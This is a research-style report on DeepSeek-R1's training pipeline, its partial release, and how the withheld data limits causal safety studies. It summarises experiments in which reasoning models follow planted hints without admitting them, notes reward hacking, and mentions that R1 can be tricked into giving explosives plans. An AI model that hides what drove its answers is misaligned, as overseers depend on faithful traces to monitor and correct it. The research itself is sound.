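# What DeepSeek-R1's release withheld and how it limited causal safety studies

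## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained and what was published

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model designed for reasoning problems such as mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, released it on 20 January 2025. Before answering, R1 writes out its working, trying an approach, checking it and sometimes starting again. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 had worked in much the same way since September 2024, but OpenAI disclosed neither the traces nor the training method. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and explained in a paper how it had trained the model. By September 2025 people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

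DeepSeek released R1's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. A model has open weights when anyone can obtain these numbers, even if nothing else is released. A fully open model also comes with its training data, its training code and its intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from partway through training. R1 has open weights but is not fully open. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to use the model, but it matters to safety researchers who want to know where R1's habits come from, e.g., why it rechecks its steps or reasons its way into answering a harmful request. Training produced those habits, and DeepSeek did not release most of the training materials.

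### From the base model to R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give DeepSeek's fullest account of the training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a Nature article with an 83-page supplement. R1's training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which is a model that has learned only to predict text. It has 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages and e-books.

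A base model continues a text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further, mainly with two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, each response receives a score, or reward, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually apply SFT before RL. Guo and colleagues suspected that human examples would confine the model to human ways of reasoning, so in their first experiment they skipped SFT and applied RL directly to V3-Base, producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

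A short template instructed R1-Zero to put its reasoning between two tags and its answer after them. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program scored each response on whether the final answer matched a reference answer (or, for code, whether the solution passed a set of tests) and whether the reasoning was between the tags. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score. The RL algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared the responses to the same question and made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces also grew much longer. Guo and colleagues found more reflection in them as training went on, with a sudden increase at one point in the use of the word "wait".

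However, R1-Zero switched between Chinese and English within a trace, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its RL had not covered. DeepSeek intended R1 to keep the reasoning ability and fix these faults. It trained R1 from V3-Base, using R1-Zero as a source of examples, rather than training R1-Zero further.

To get the examples, DeepSeek collected thousands of questions, sampled several answers to each from R1-Zero and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, then rewrote the traces in a conversational, first-person style. DeepSeek says in the supplement that it did this mainly to improve the product, since users find such traces more engaging. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the rewritten traces, which are the cold-start data, and called the resulting intermediate checkpoint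 DeepSeek-R1-Dev1.

Dev1 then went through a first RL stage, which largely repeated the R1-Zero procedure. DeepSeek added one reward, for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. This reward made the traces easier to read but the model slightly worse at its tasks. The resulting checkpoint is Dev2.

DeepSeek next used Dev2 to generate training data by rejection sampling, which means sampling many answers to a question and keeping only the correct ones. It also discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. It then added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, some of them from V3's fine-tuning data, for a total of about 800,000.

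Fine-tuning on this collection produced Dev3. According to the original preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek started this fine-tuning from V3-Base again, not from Dev2. R1 therefore inherited no weights from Dev2, so the first RL stage could have influenced R1 only through the text of the examples that passed the filters.

The last stage was a second round of RL, which started from Dev3 and ran for 1,700 steps. Questions with checkable answers kept their rule-based rewards. For general requests, where no simple rule can separate a good response from a bad one, DeepSeek used reward models, neural networks it had trained to score responses for helpfulness and safety. It added the general requests and the preference-based rewards from these models only for the final 400 steps. Guo and colleagues found that longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns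 to get high scores without giving better answers. The checkpoint at the end of this stage is R1.

Guo and colleagues tested every stage on some twenty benchmarks. Four of them show the pattern:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, % correct) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
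| Aider-Polyglot (editing code, %) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers, % win rate) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Dev1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero but is much worse at mathematics, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of the cold-start dataset. The first RL stage restores most of the mathematical ability. General answers improve most at the very end, with the reward models. These results show at which stage an ability arrived but not which change caused it, because a stage could alter the data, the rewards and the kind of training together. The benchmarks all measure ability or user preference rather than safety, so they don't show at which stage R1 acquired or lost a safety-relevant habit.

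DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. DeepSeek applied only SFT to these models and left it to other researchers to apply RL.

### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

In the supplement's "Open Weights, Code, and Data" section, DeepSeek says it released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models, the inference code (the program that runs a finished model) and a data sample. Guo and colleagues say in the article's data availability statement that the samples come from their rejection sampling and their RL prompts. The section doesn't mention the base model, V3-Base, but DeepSeek has published that too. OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in an index of how open AI models are,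 links to its weights.

The table gives the position as of January 2026.

| Status | Items |
|---|---|
| Released | Weights of R1 and R1-Zero; weights of the six distilled models; weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base; inference code; a sample of the rejection-sampling data and RL prompts |
| Described but not released | The cold-start data; the full set of RL questions; the 800,000 fine-tuning examples; the RL training code; the helpfulness and safety reward models and the data behind them; Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3; the checkpoints saved during R1-Zero's training |
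| Not described | The largest sources of public, licensed and human-made data; the name of the web crawler and how site owners can opt out of it; the instructions, pay and location of the people who made or annotated data |

The descriptions in the middle row vary considerably in quality. DeepSeek gave counts by subject for the RL questions and explained how the program scored them. For the training code, it published a diagram of four modules and explained how they pass work to each other. An experienced engineer could imitate this design but could not run it. For Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, DeepSeek published a recipe and a column of scores. The bottom row is based on the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, a December 2025 assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The center looked for each of these facts in DeepSeek's public documents and did not find them.

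DeepSeek's availability statements list which weights, code and data are available but give no reason for the omissions. The company does explain some technical choices at length, such as why it avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks. The magazine Science News asked DeepSeek about the Nature article and received no reply. Nature published the referees' exchanges with the company as a separate file, which might contain an explanation. Commercial secrecy, copyright and the labour of cleaning up internal code are plausible motives, but attributing any of them to DeepSeek would be guesswork.

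### Three versions of the paper

What outsiders know about R1's training grew in steps, because DeepSeek published its account three times.

The January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, already gave the template, the rule-based rewards, the order of the stages and the approximate sizes of the fine-tuning sets. It also described two methods that had failed: rewarding individual reasoning steps and searching through a tree of partial answers. It omitted much of what someone would need to repeat the work, including the learning rates, the number of RL questions and the scores for the checkpoints between V3-Base and R1.

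In the version published in Nature in September 2025, Guo and colleagues added the settings of both RL stages, how they built the two reward models, and the results for Dev1 to Dev3. The supplement added the number of RL questions in each subject, the prompts that DeepSeek used for rewriting and judging, an example of reward hacking, a safety evaluation, and the training cost. The referees prompted some of these changes. Scientific American reported that the team responded to their comments by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of data and the model's safety, and by toning down descriptions that made the model sound human.

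One of the added settings is the maximum response length, which Guo and colleagues doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. They report in the methods section that both response length and performance jumped as a result. At least part of the growth in R1-Zero's traces therefore had an external cause, though in the main text they attribute it only to "intrinsic adaptation". Readers could not have learned this from the length curve alone. The longer limit may also explain why R1-Zero's AIME score is 77.9% in the article but 71.0% in the preprint.

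On 4 January 2026 DeepSeek posted a revision of the preprint that merges the article and the supplement into one document. The revised section on weights, code and data no longer mentions a data sample. It instead contains the sentence "We also release SFT and RL data to the public at xxx", with a placeholder for the address, followed by a remark that the company had uploaded the data as an attachment during review. This looks like a leftover from the manuscript that DeepSeek submitted to Nature. It may mean that the company once intended to publish the full datasets, or it may refer to the same samples that the Nature version offers.

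The revision adds no training code, reward model or further checkpoint to the list of releases, and it doesn't announce any release for later in 2026. A month before the revision, the OSAI Index's editors had looked at R1's public repository and found no code in it.

### The dispute over how open the release was

Two of the Nature referees publicly praised the disclosure. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the peer review of a major language model was "a very welcome precedent". He argued that unless companies share a large part of the process, it is hard for outsiders to evaluate whether their systems pose risks. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve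 its algorithms.

Kambhampati approved of DeepSeek publishing its method, but not of the company's interpretation of it. He pointed out that R1-Zero's training reward depends on the outcome, so when an answer is right, every token before it gets credit, including those in detours and dead ends. He therefore doubts that the traces match the steps the model takes to reach its answer. He also doubts that a fixed benchmark can distinguish reasoning from memory, since the problems may have been in the model's training data. The published materials can't resolve this second doubt, because that would require searching the training data, which only DeepSeek can do.

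Critics first raised questions about the data. Soon after the January release, the Open Data Institute (ODI) asked where it had come from and how DeepSeek had used it. After the Nature publication, the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence published a critical review of the study by an AI governance researcher, who summarised the criticism in a blog post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The researcher objects that the supplement gives detailed counts of the mathematics problems and code but omits where the data came from, how the company collected it, and whether it contains biases or raises copyright issues. The post compares this to reporting a chemical experiment without naming the reagents. The review recommends mandatory, structured documentation of datasets and independent audits.

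Most of this criticism is fair, but some of it goes too far. According to the post, the main text covers the training data in a single sentence, which attributes all of it to the internet. But Guo and colleagues also state that the prompts for the helpfulness reward model came from open datasets or consenting users, and the supplement names two programming-contest sites, Codeforces and AtCoder, with the number of problems from each. These are exceptions. DeepSeek names no source for most of the mathematics examples, which make up about half of the 800,000 total.

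The two openness indexes, which use checklists, give similar results. The OSAI Index lists R1's weights as open but found no training code, no documentation of the data and no datasheet, the standard form for describing a dataset. Its entry is partly out of date. In December 2025 it still stated that there was no peer-reviewed paper and that DeepSeek had published nothing about its post-training data, which the supplement contradicts. Stanford CRFM's assessment is better evidence because it took the supplement into account. Its first fifteen indicators all concern data, and DeepSeek scored on four of them, for saying which models generated its synthetic data and why, and for describing in general terms how it filters its data and for what purpose. It scored zero on every indicator about who or what supplied the rest of the data.

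Much of the disagreement about how open R1 was comes from what it is compared with. The referees were right to call it a remarkably open release compared with o1, about which OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing. But it lacks nearly everything a fully open release would include beyond the final model and a good description. The referees may also have seen more than the public did, if the remark about an attachment in the January 2026 revision is accurate.

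In January 2025 the press reported that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the Nature referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged in the supplement that the web pages used to train V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that she found the denial as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Tunstall said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested DeepSeek had no need of OpenAI's outputs. Those attempts are good evidence that the recipe works without the outputs, but they don't show what DeepSeek did. A direct check would have to begin with the cold-start data and the 800,000 examples, which DeepSeek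 did not release.

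## What finished weights can show and what a causal study of training needs

The withheld examples matter beyond the dispute with OpenAI. A reasoning disposition is a stable tendency in how a model reasons, such as admitting or hiding that it relied on a hint. Explaining R1's dispositions requires a causal study of training, which identifies the part of the training that produced a behaviour. Researchers can do a great deal of safety research with R1's weights alone, but very little of this kind.

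### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have four main ways to study why a model behaves as it does, and each needs different material.

| Method | What researchers do | What they need | What R1's release provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on the finished model | Edit a reasoning trace or the model's internal activations and see whether the output changes | Final weights | Everything needed |
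| Checkpoint comparison | Run one test on copies of the model saved during training | Intermediate checkpoints | None, only V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1 |
| Data tracing | Look for the training examples that produced a behaviour | Training data, and usually the weights | A sample of the data |
| Retraining | Change one ingredient, train again and compare the two models | Starting weights, data, code, any reward models, computing power | Starting weights |

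The simplest intervention is to cut a trace short and make the model answer immediately. If it gives the same answer wherever researchers cut, the rest of the trace had little effect on the answer. Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, intervened inside the network of the 7-billion-weight distilled version of R1. They studied the word "Wait", which R1-style models often write when they start to recheck their work. They gave the model 200 school mathematics problems, asking for detailed reasoning in one version and concise reasoning in the other, and recorded how the activations (the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next) differed between the two. Then they added or subtracted this difference in the model's early and middle layers. Adding it made words like "but" and "however" more prominent in later layers and "Wait" more likely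 in the output. Subtracting it favoured "so" and "therefore" and made "Wait" less likely.

This is good causal evidence about what triggers "Wait" in the model as it is now, but it doesn't show how the model came to work this way. The mechanism may already have existed in the Qwen model that DeepSeek started from, or it may have appeared during distillation. Du and colleagues found the same sequence of stages in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which Alibaba released itself. The sequence may come from the way Alibaba trains its base models, or two different kinds of later training may have produced it. The weights are compatible with either history, so further steering experiments on them would not show which is correct.

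Comparing checkpoints from different points in training can show when a behaviour changed, which finished weights alone cannot. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) was able to use 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a fully open model. All 13 descend from one base model, and they include separate checkpoints from after fine-tuning and after RL. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also compared checkpoints, to follow a model's tendency to agree with its user from pretraining onwards. Like DeepSeek's own scores for each stage, however, this timing does not establish what caused a change. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which compared two fine-tuned Olmo 3 checkpoints, warns that such comparisons do not isolate the causal contribution of any one stage.

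Data tracing would narrow the search to particular examples, but researchers can hardly begin it for R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of R1's traces, describes R1-Zero's reasoning data as "from unknown sources". The problem is common. *Olmo 3* (2025), which introduced the model of the same name, points out that the leading open RL experiments all start from models with undisclosed pretraining data, so researchers can't easily study how that data affects the results of RL.

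Retraining gives the strongest evidence. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems twice, once with standard RL and once with a modified version in which only the tokens of the reasoning trace contributed directly to the weight updates. The problems, the rewards and the way the model generated its answers stayed the same. Neither run included hints. The researchers then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. Both versions of the model followed the hints about equally often, but under standard RL the model acknowledged them less and less as training went on. Under the modified update, about 90% of the traces that followed a hint still reflected it at least implicitly, and accuracy on problems without hints was no worse. Because only the update differed between the runs, it is the likely reason the results differed.

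Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, varied the order of training and measured how much the answer depended on the reasoning by cutting traces short at every token. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with RL alone on 40 kinds of puzzle, this dependence fell on 19. Fine-tuning on a small set of good traces before the RL raised it substantially. R1 had such a fine-tuning step and R1-Zero did not, so the result may be relevant to the difference between them. But the study tested a model with 3 billion weights that had already learned to follow instructions.

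Nobody outside DeepSeek can run a comparison like this on R1's own recipe, mainly because they lack its data, reward models and code. Computing cost is a smaller obstacle. *DeepSeek-R1* puts R1's training, without R1-Zero's, at 41,000 hours on H800 chips, or about $82,000 at rental prices. A well-funded laboratory could pay for several such runs and download V3-Base as the starting point. But it would have to create replacements for the missing parts, and any effect it found would be an effect of its own recipe.

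### What the hint tests found

The best-known safety experiments on R1 concern faithfulness, the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what determined the answer. In most of them, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option and check whether the trace mentions the hint's influence. In one illustration, a model correctly identifies the Mississippian culture as the temple-mound builders. When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor prefers the Hohokam, the model picks the Hohokam and explains that they are associated with temple mounds, without mentioning the professor.

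That illustration comes from Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*. They tried seven kinds of hint on questions from MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects, and had a second language model judge the traces. A trace that only repeated the hint did not count as admitting its influence. With the professor hint, R1 described the influence 59% of the time, while the chat model DeepSeek-V3 did so 7% of the time. R1's rate varied a lot with the hint. It was 34% for a long argument in favour of one option, 25% for a black square placed next to an option, and close to zero when the user only said "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?"

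Chua and Evans wanted to explain why R1 did better than V3. R1's rewards depended mostly on the final answer, whereas developers of ordinary chat models have mainly used reward models that score the whole response. Such a reward model might score a tidy justification above an awkward admission. A proper test would have required the developers' reward models, which Chua and Evans could not access, so they used GPT-4o instead. It scored pairs of responses that gave the same answer, one admitting the hint and one hiding it, for how well they followed instructions. Depending on which model had written the responses, GPT-4o gave the higher score to the one that hid the hint in 63% to 71% of the pairs that were not draws. Chua and Evans call this indirect evidence, which seems right, because DeepSeek's reward models may have scored the responses differently.

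The paper's comparison of R1 with V3 doesn't identify a cause either, because the two models share a base model but differ in everything DeepSeek did afterwards. In a smaller result, the distilled Llama model with 70 billion weights admitted the professor hint 48% of the time, while the original Llama almost never did. The two models differ only in the fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples, so that fine-tuning must have caused the change. This is a causal finding about training, and anyone can check it because both sets of weights are public. However, it only shows the effect of the dataset as a whole. Without the examples, nobody can say whether the model learned to admit the hint from traces that admit hints, from long traces in general or from something else.

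In the same year, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested R1 and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude admitted using the hints 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time, and that traces that hid a hint tended to be longer than those that admitted one. Young adds that, in the Anthropic team's training experiments, rewarding correct outcomes increased admission only modestly before the effect levelled off. Where RL led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Anthropic could run these experiments because it trains its own models. It had only the finished version of R1, so there is no comparable training experiment to help explain R1's 39% rate.

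Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with open weights, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. R1 was among the most easily swayed, switching to the hinted answer in 41.2% of cases on average. It acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of those cases, nearly twice the rate Anthropic had found. Young suggests that the higher rate may reflect more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model. The model could have been updated because Young used an API, an online service that runs a model and returns its text, instead of running the weights directly. Such a service may also compress the weights or add instructions.

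The choice of judge alone makes a large difference to R1's measured rate. A second method of classifying the responses, which began with a keyword search, put it at 94.8%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If so, leaving the hint out is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it is taken to be in all three studies. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than quoting any single percentage for R1.

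Young's 12 models admitted hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and size explained almost none of the variation. QwQ-32B admitted them 56.3% of the time and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think 81.0%, though both have 32 billion weights. Young concludes that training method matters more than scale. That may well be true, but the study can't show it because the models came from different companies and differ in data, architecture and training all at once. For most of them, Young also had only a label for the training, such as "RL" or "RL+SFT".

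### Tracing one silent hint

Suppose R1 follows a professor hint and does not mention it. Six parts of its history could be responsible.

1. Pretraining. V3-Base learned from web pages and books, which contain many justifications that people wrote after making up their minds. Some of the pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models, which may have had the same habit.
2. R1-Zero's RL. A correct answer earned the same reward whether or not the trace mentioned where it came from, and R1-Zero's traces then became the raw material for the cold-start data.
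3. The cold-start data. Annotators and V3 rewrote those traces to sound natural, and they may have removed remarks about the wording of the prompt.
4. R1's first RL stage. The reward for a correct answer again did not depend on what the trace mentioned.
5. The 800,000 examples. DeepSeek filtered the traces for correctness and readability, and for some general tasks it had V3 write the reasoning. V3 is the model that admitted the professor hint only 7% of the time.
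6. R1's second RL stage. DeepSeek's safety reward model scored the reasoning as well as the answer, so it could have favoured some traces over others.

Of these models, outsiders can download V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1. None of the three studies above tested V3-Base or R1-Zero, but someone could give all three models the same hinted questions. If R1 uses the hints without mentioning them, there are four possible results for the other two models.

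| V3-Base | R1-Zero | What this would exclude | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits hints | Admits hints | That pretraining is enough to produce the habit, with or without R1-Zero's RL | Whether the rewriting, the fine-tuning, R1's own RL or a combination produced it |
| Admits hints | Hides hints | That the habit requires rewritten traces, fine-tuning or reward models | Whether R1 learned it from R1-Zero's traces or acquired it separately |
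| Hides hints | Hides hints | That the habit requires any training after pretraining | Whether later stages kept it, or removed it and brought it back |
| Hides hints | Admits hints | That the habit always survives RL of R1-Zero's kind | Whether R1 kept it from V3-Base or acquired it again |

So the comparison could refute some general claims about what is enough or necessary to make a model built on V3-Base hide hints, but it could not rule out any of the six parts as a contributor to the habit in R1. In the first row, for example, even R1's first RL stage could still have contributed. It used nearly the same rewards as R1-Zero's training, but it might have had a different effect because it started from a fine-tuned model.

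R1-Zero contributed text to R1's training but no weights, so comparing the two models does not show how the cold-start data and later stages changed R1. If R1-Zero admitted using hints and R1 did not, we could not conclude that a later stage had removed the habit, because R1 may not have had it at any point in training.

V3-Base and R1-Zero are the models before and after a single RL run, so comparing them would show what that run did, though only to R1-Zero. The comparison is difficult because a base model does not reliably answer questions. A researcher would probably have to put worked examples into V3-Base's prompt, and these could affect whether it mentions a hint.

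The same researcher could get much closer to an answer with the withheld material. Comparing Dev3 with R1 would isolate the effect of the second RL stage. A checkpoint from step 1,300 of that stage, just before DeepSeek added the reward models, would help separate the effects of the earlier and later steps. Comparing the cold-start traces before and after rewriting would show whether rewriting had removed mentions of the prompt. The researcher could test the effect of the safety reward model by repeating the last 400 steps without it.

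### The case for working with weights alone

One can object that safety doesn't require all this. A company that wants to monitor R1 by reading its traces needs to know whether they are reliable, but has little need to know which training stage made them so. DeepSeek makes a related point in *DeepSeek-R1*, that the distilled models should help researchers understand the mechanisms behind long reasoning traces. Du and colleagues used one of these models to study those mechanisms, and their method can also be used to make a model recheck its work more or less often.

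Weights also allow much more than an API does. Jia and colleagues compared the 14-billion-weight distilled version of R1 with Qwen3-8B on questions where a hint had changed the answer. The distilled model acknowledged the hint 54.3% of the time and Qwen3-8B 89.4%. They then used the weights to calculate how sensitive each answer was to the words of the prompt and to the words of the trace. This ranked the models in the same order without a judge having to read the traces for acknowledgments. Researchers could also resolve much of the disagreement over R1's own rate, reported as 39% or 74.8%, without training data by running both sets of hints on one downloaded copy of R1 and applying both judges to the results.

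The objection is correct for detecting unwanted behavior, and often for controlling it, but it is much weaker for preventing it. A developer who wants the next model to disclose the hints it uses has to decide whether to rewrite the cold-start traces, whether to let a reward model score the reasoning, and whether to change the RL update. The developer can use R1's weights to measure how often R1 hides its use of a hint, but not to determine which of these changes would have lowered that rate.

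## The training data: prompts, rewritten traces and 800,000 examples

A developer deciding whether to rewrite cold-start traces would learn most from seeing what DeepSeek's rewriting changed, but DeepSeek withheld those traces and almost all the other text it used to train R1. It published counts and a description of how it made each dataset, mostly in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The table lists the counts for both the RL questions and the fine-tuning examples.

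| Subject | RL questions | Fine-tuning examples | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 17,000, plus 8,000 bug-fixing problems | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 22,000 | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 15,000 | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General requests | 66,000, plus 12,000 on harmlessness | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The cold-start traces are missing from the table because DeepSeek says only that there were thousands of them.

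### The questions for reinforcement learning

The RL datasets contain questions and a means of checking the answers, but no reasoning for the model to imitate. The mathematics problems come from exams and competitions, ranging from regional contests to international Olympiads. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so the model was rewarded in mathematics when its answer matched the correct number, expression or equation. The code problems are competition tasks and bugs reported in software projects on GitHub. The logic questions are brain teasers from the web and program-generated puzzles.

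The science questions are all multiple choice. About 10,000 (46.5%) concern chemistry and nearly 7,000 (30.7%) biology. In the Nature article's ethics statement, Guo and colleagues warn that users can trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. The percentages don't show whether any of the chemistry questions contributed to this risk, since school questions about reaction rates and questions about energetic materials would both count as chemistry.

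The counts also don't fit what DeepSeek reports about R1-Zero. That model trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, or 332,800 questions counting repeats. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the length of the run as 1.6 epochs (passes through the whole dataset), which implies 208,000 distinct questions. But the table lists only 80,000 reasoning questions, or 88,000 with the bug-fixing problems, and R1-Zero would have gone through those about four times.

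The table may describe a different run, since DeepSeek introduces it with a remark about the general questions it added for R1. R1-Zero could have had a larger set. Alternatively, the number of epochs may be wrong. The general questions cannot explain the gap, because R1-Zero did not train on them and they would raise the total only to 166,000.

The discrepancy matters for anyone studying where R1-Zero's behaviour came from. If 208,000 is right, DeepSeek has not described some 120,000 of the questions used to train the model. If 88,000 is right, R1-Zero made about 60 attempts at each question instead of about 26, which would have given it more chances to memorise answers. The list of questions would show which figure is correct.

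### How DeepSeek rewrote R1-Zero's traces

When DeepSeek selected R1-Zero's traces for the cold-start data, it checked mathematical answers with SymPy, a program for algebra, and used simple rules to remove traces that repeated themselves or mixed languages.

Code was harder to check. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two contest sites that do not publish their test cases, so it used an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generated tests. It discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then selected tests that known incorrect solutions failed.

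Human annotators then rewrote some of the surviving traces in what DeepSeek calls a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek prompted a language model with these examples to rewrite more traces in the same style, and people checked the results again. DeepSeek-V3 also polished the reasoning, translated it into the language of the question where necessary, and wrote the solution that follows each trace, because R1-Zero had given only a final answer.

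These steps changed the reasoning in the traces as well as the wording. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". They also preferred traces that start by making sense of the problem and then reason with reflection and verification. DeepSeek therefore also selected for R1's habit of checking itself, which is often cited as a product of RL, although R1-Zero certainly developed such a habit without examples.

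DeepSeek says the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not indicate that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. It also concedes that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

The supplement contains the full prompt V3 received for writing the solutions, including the instruction to stay faithful to the trace and add no new steps or conclusions. For rewriting the traces themselves, DeepSeek quotes only the instruction to translate. Outsiders therefore don't know whether V3 was allowed to cut a step, add a check or remove a remark about the wording of the question.

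V3 also wrote some traces from scratch. For very easy sums, DeepSeek showed it a few short worked examples, one of which begins "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4", and had it continue in the same way. Elsewhere in the supplement, DeepSeek says R1 learned to adjust the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, and tends to use fewer than 100 tokens for a question like 1 + 1. RL may well have taught R1 to do this. But the cold-start data already contained short traces for the same kind of question, written by V3, and DeepSeek doesn't describe any RL that trained V3 on reasoning length.

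DeepSeek gave an earlier, different account of the cold-start data in its January 2025 preprint. In a passage that Stanford CRFM quotes, the company said it had explored several approaches, including prompting models directly for detailed answers with reflection and verification, but it did not name those models. In the later account, DeepSeek mentions only R1-Zero and its own chat models. The two accounts are compatible if DeepSeek tried the other approaches and abandoned them, but it doesn't say so in the preprint.

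### The 800,000 examples

The fine-tuning set has 804,745 examples. Mathematics and code make up about three quarters of the examples and 92% of the text, because their traces are long. General requests make up 22% of the examples but about 6% of the text.

DeepSeek describes the set in the text as about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, but the four reasoning subjects in the table add up to 627,000. This is probably because DeepSeek counts software-engineering examples, such as program repair and web development, as non-reasoning data in the text and as code in the table.

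The reasoning examples are correct responses from Dev2, the checkpoint at the end of the first RL stage. Where no rule could check an answer, V3 compared it with a reference. The sample prompt for this task defines a correct answer as one that matches the reference in both reasoning and conclusion. The content of the reasoning may therefore have affected whether DeepSeek kept some examples, though it had no effect on R1-Zero's reward. DeepSeek does not report how many examples V3 judged this way, or whether V3 saw the whole trace or only the solution after it.

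For the other examples, DeepSeek reused parts of the data on which it had fine-tuned V3, including what it calls "self-cognition", presumably questions about the model itself. For some of these tasks it prompted V3 to write a trace before the answer, but simple greetings got no trace. DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting. Above all, it wanted the reasoning to begin with the user's situation and needs, including unstated ones. Human annotators checked the results, which DeepSeek calls "artificial reasoning traces".

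The supplement prints one example each for mathematics, code and writing. The code trace, which should come from Dev2, a model trained with RL to reason, opens with "Okay, I need to create a Python class". The trace for a request to write a short poem opens with "Okay, I need to help the user". If DeepSeek made the poem example the way it describes for such tasks, V3, a chat model, wrote that trace by imitating a style as instructed. R1 learned from both traces, and they sound like the same writer even though they come from different models.

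### How the first RL stage reached R1

DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base for the second fine-tuning, so the first RL stage could affect R1 only through Dev2's examples. R1-Zero's influence was even less direct, because annotators and V3 rewrote its traces before DeepSeek trained Dev1 on them.

The missing data matters especially for R1 because every influence of the first RL stage on the model is somewhere in the 600,000 or so reasoning examples. If DeepSeek had continued training Dev2 instead, those effects would have remained in the weights, mixed with later changes, and no dataset would have recorded them completely. A researcher with all the examples could in principle read, count, remove or alter them, but DeepSeek has published only a sample.

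When R1 opens a trace by restating the task, as in DeepSeek's three printed examples, the restatement could have several sources. R1-Zero may have learned to restate problems because doing so helped it solve them. Annotators may have added the restatement, since DeepSeek preferred traces that begin with comprehension. V3 may have supplied it in the examples about general requests. R1's last RL stage may then have made it more common. A reader can't tell from the finished trace which of these happened, so they can't separate what RL produced from what editors wrote.

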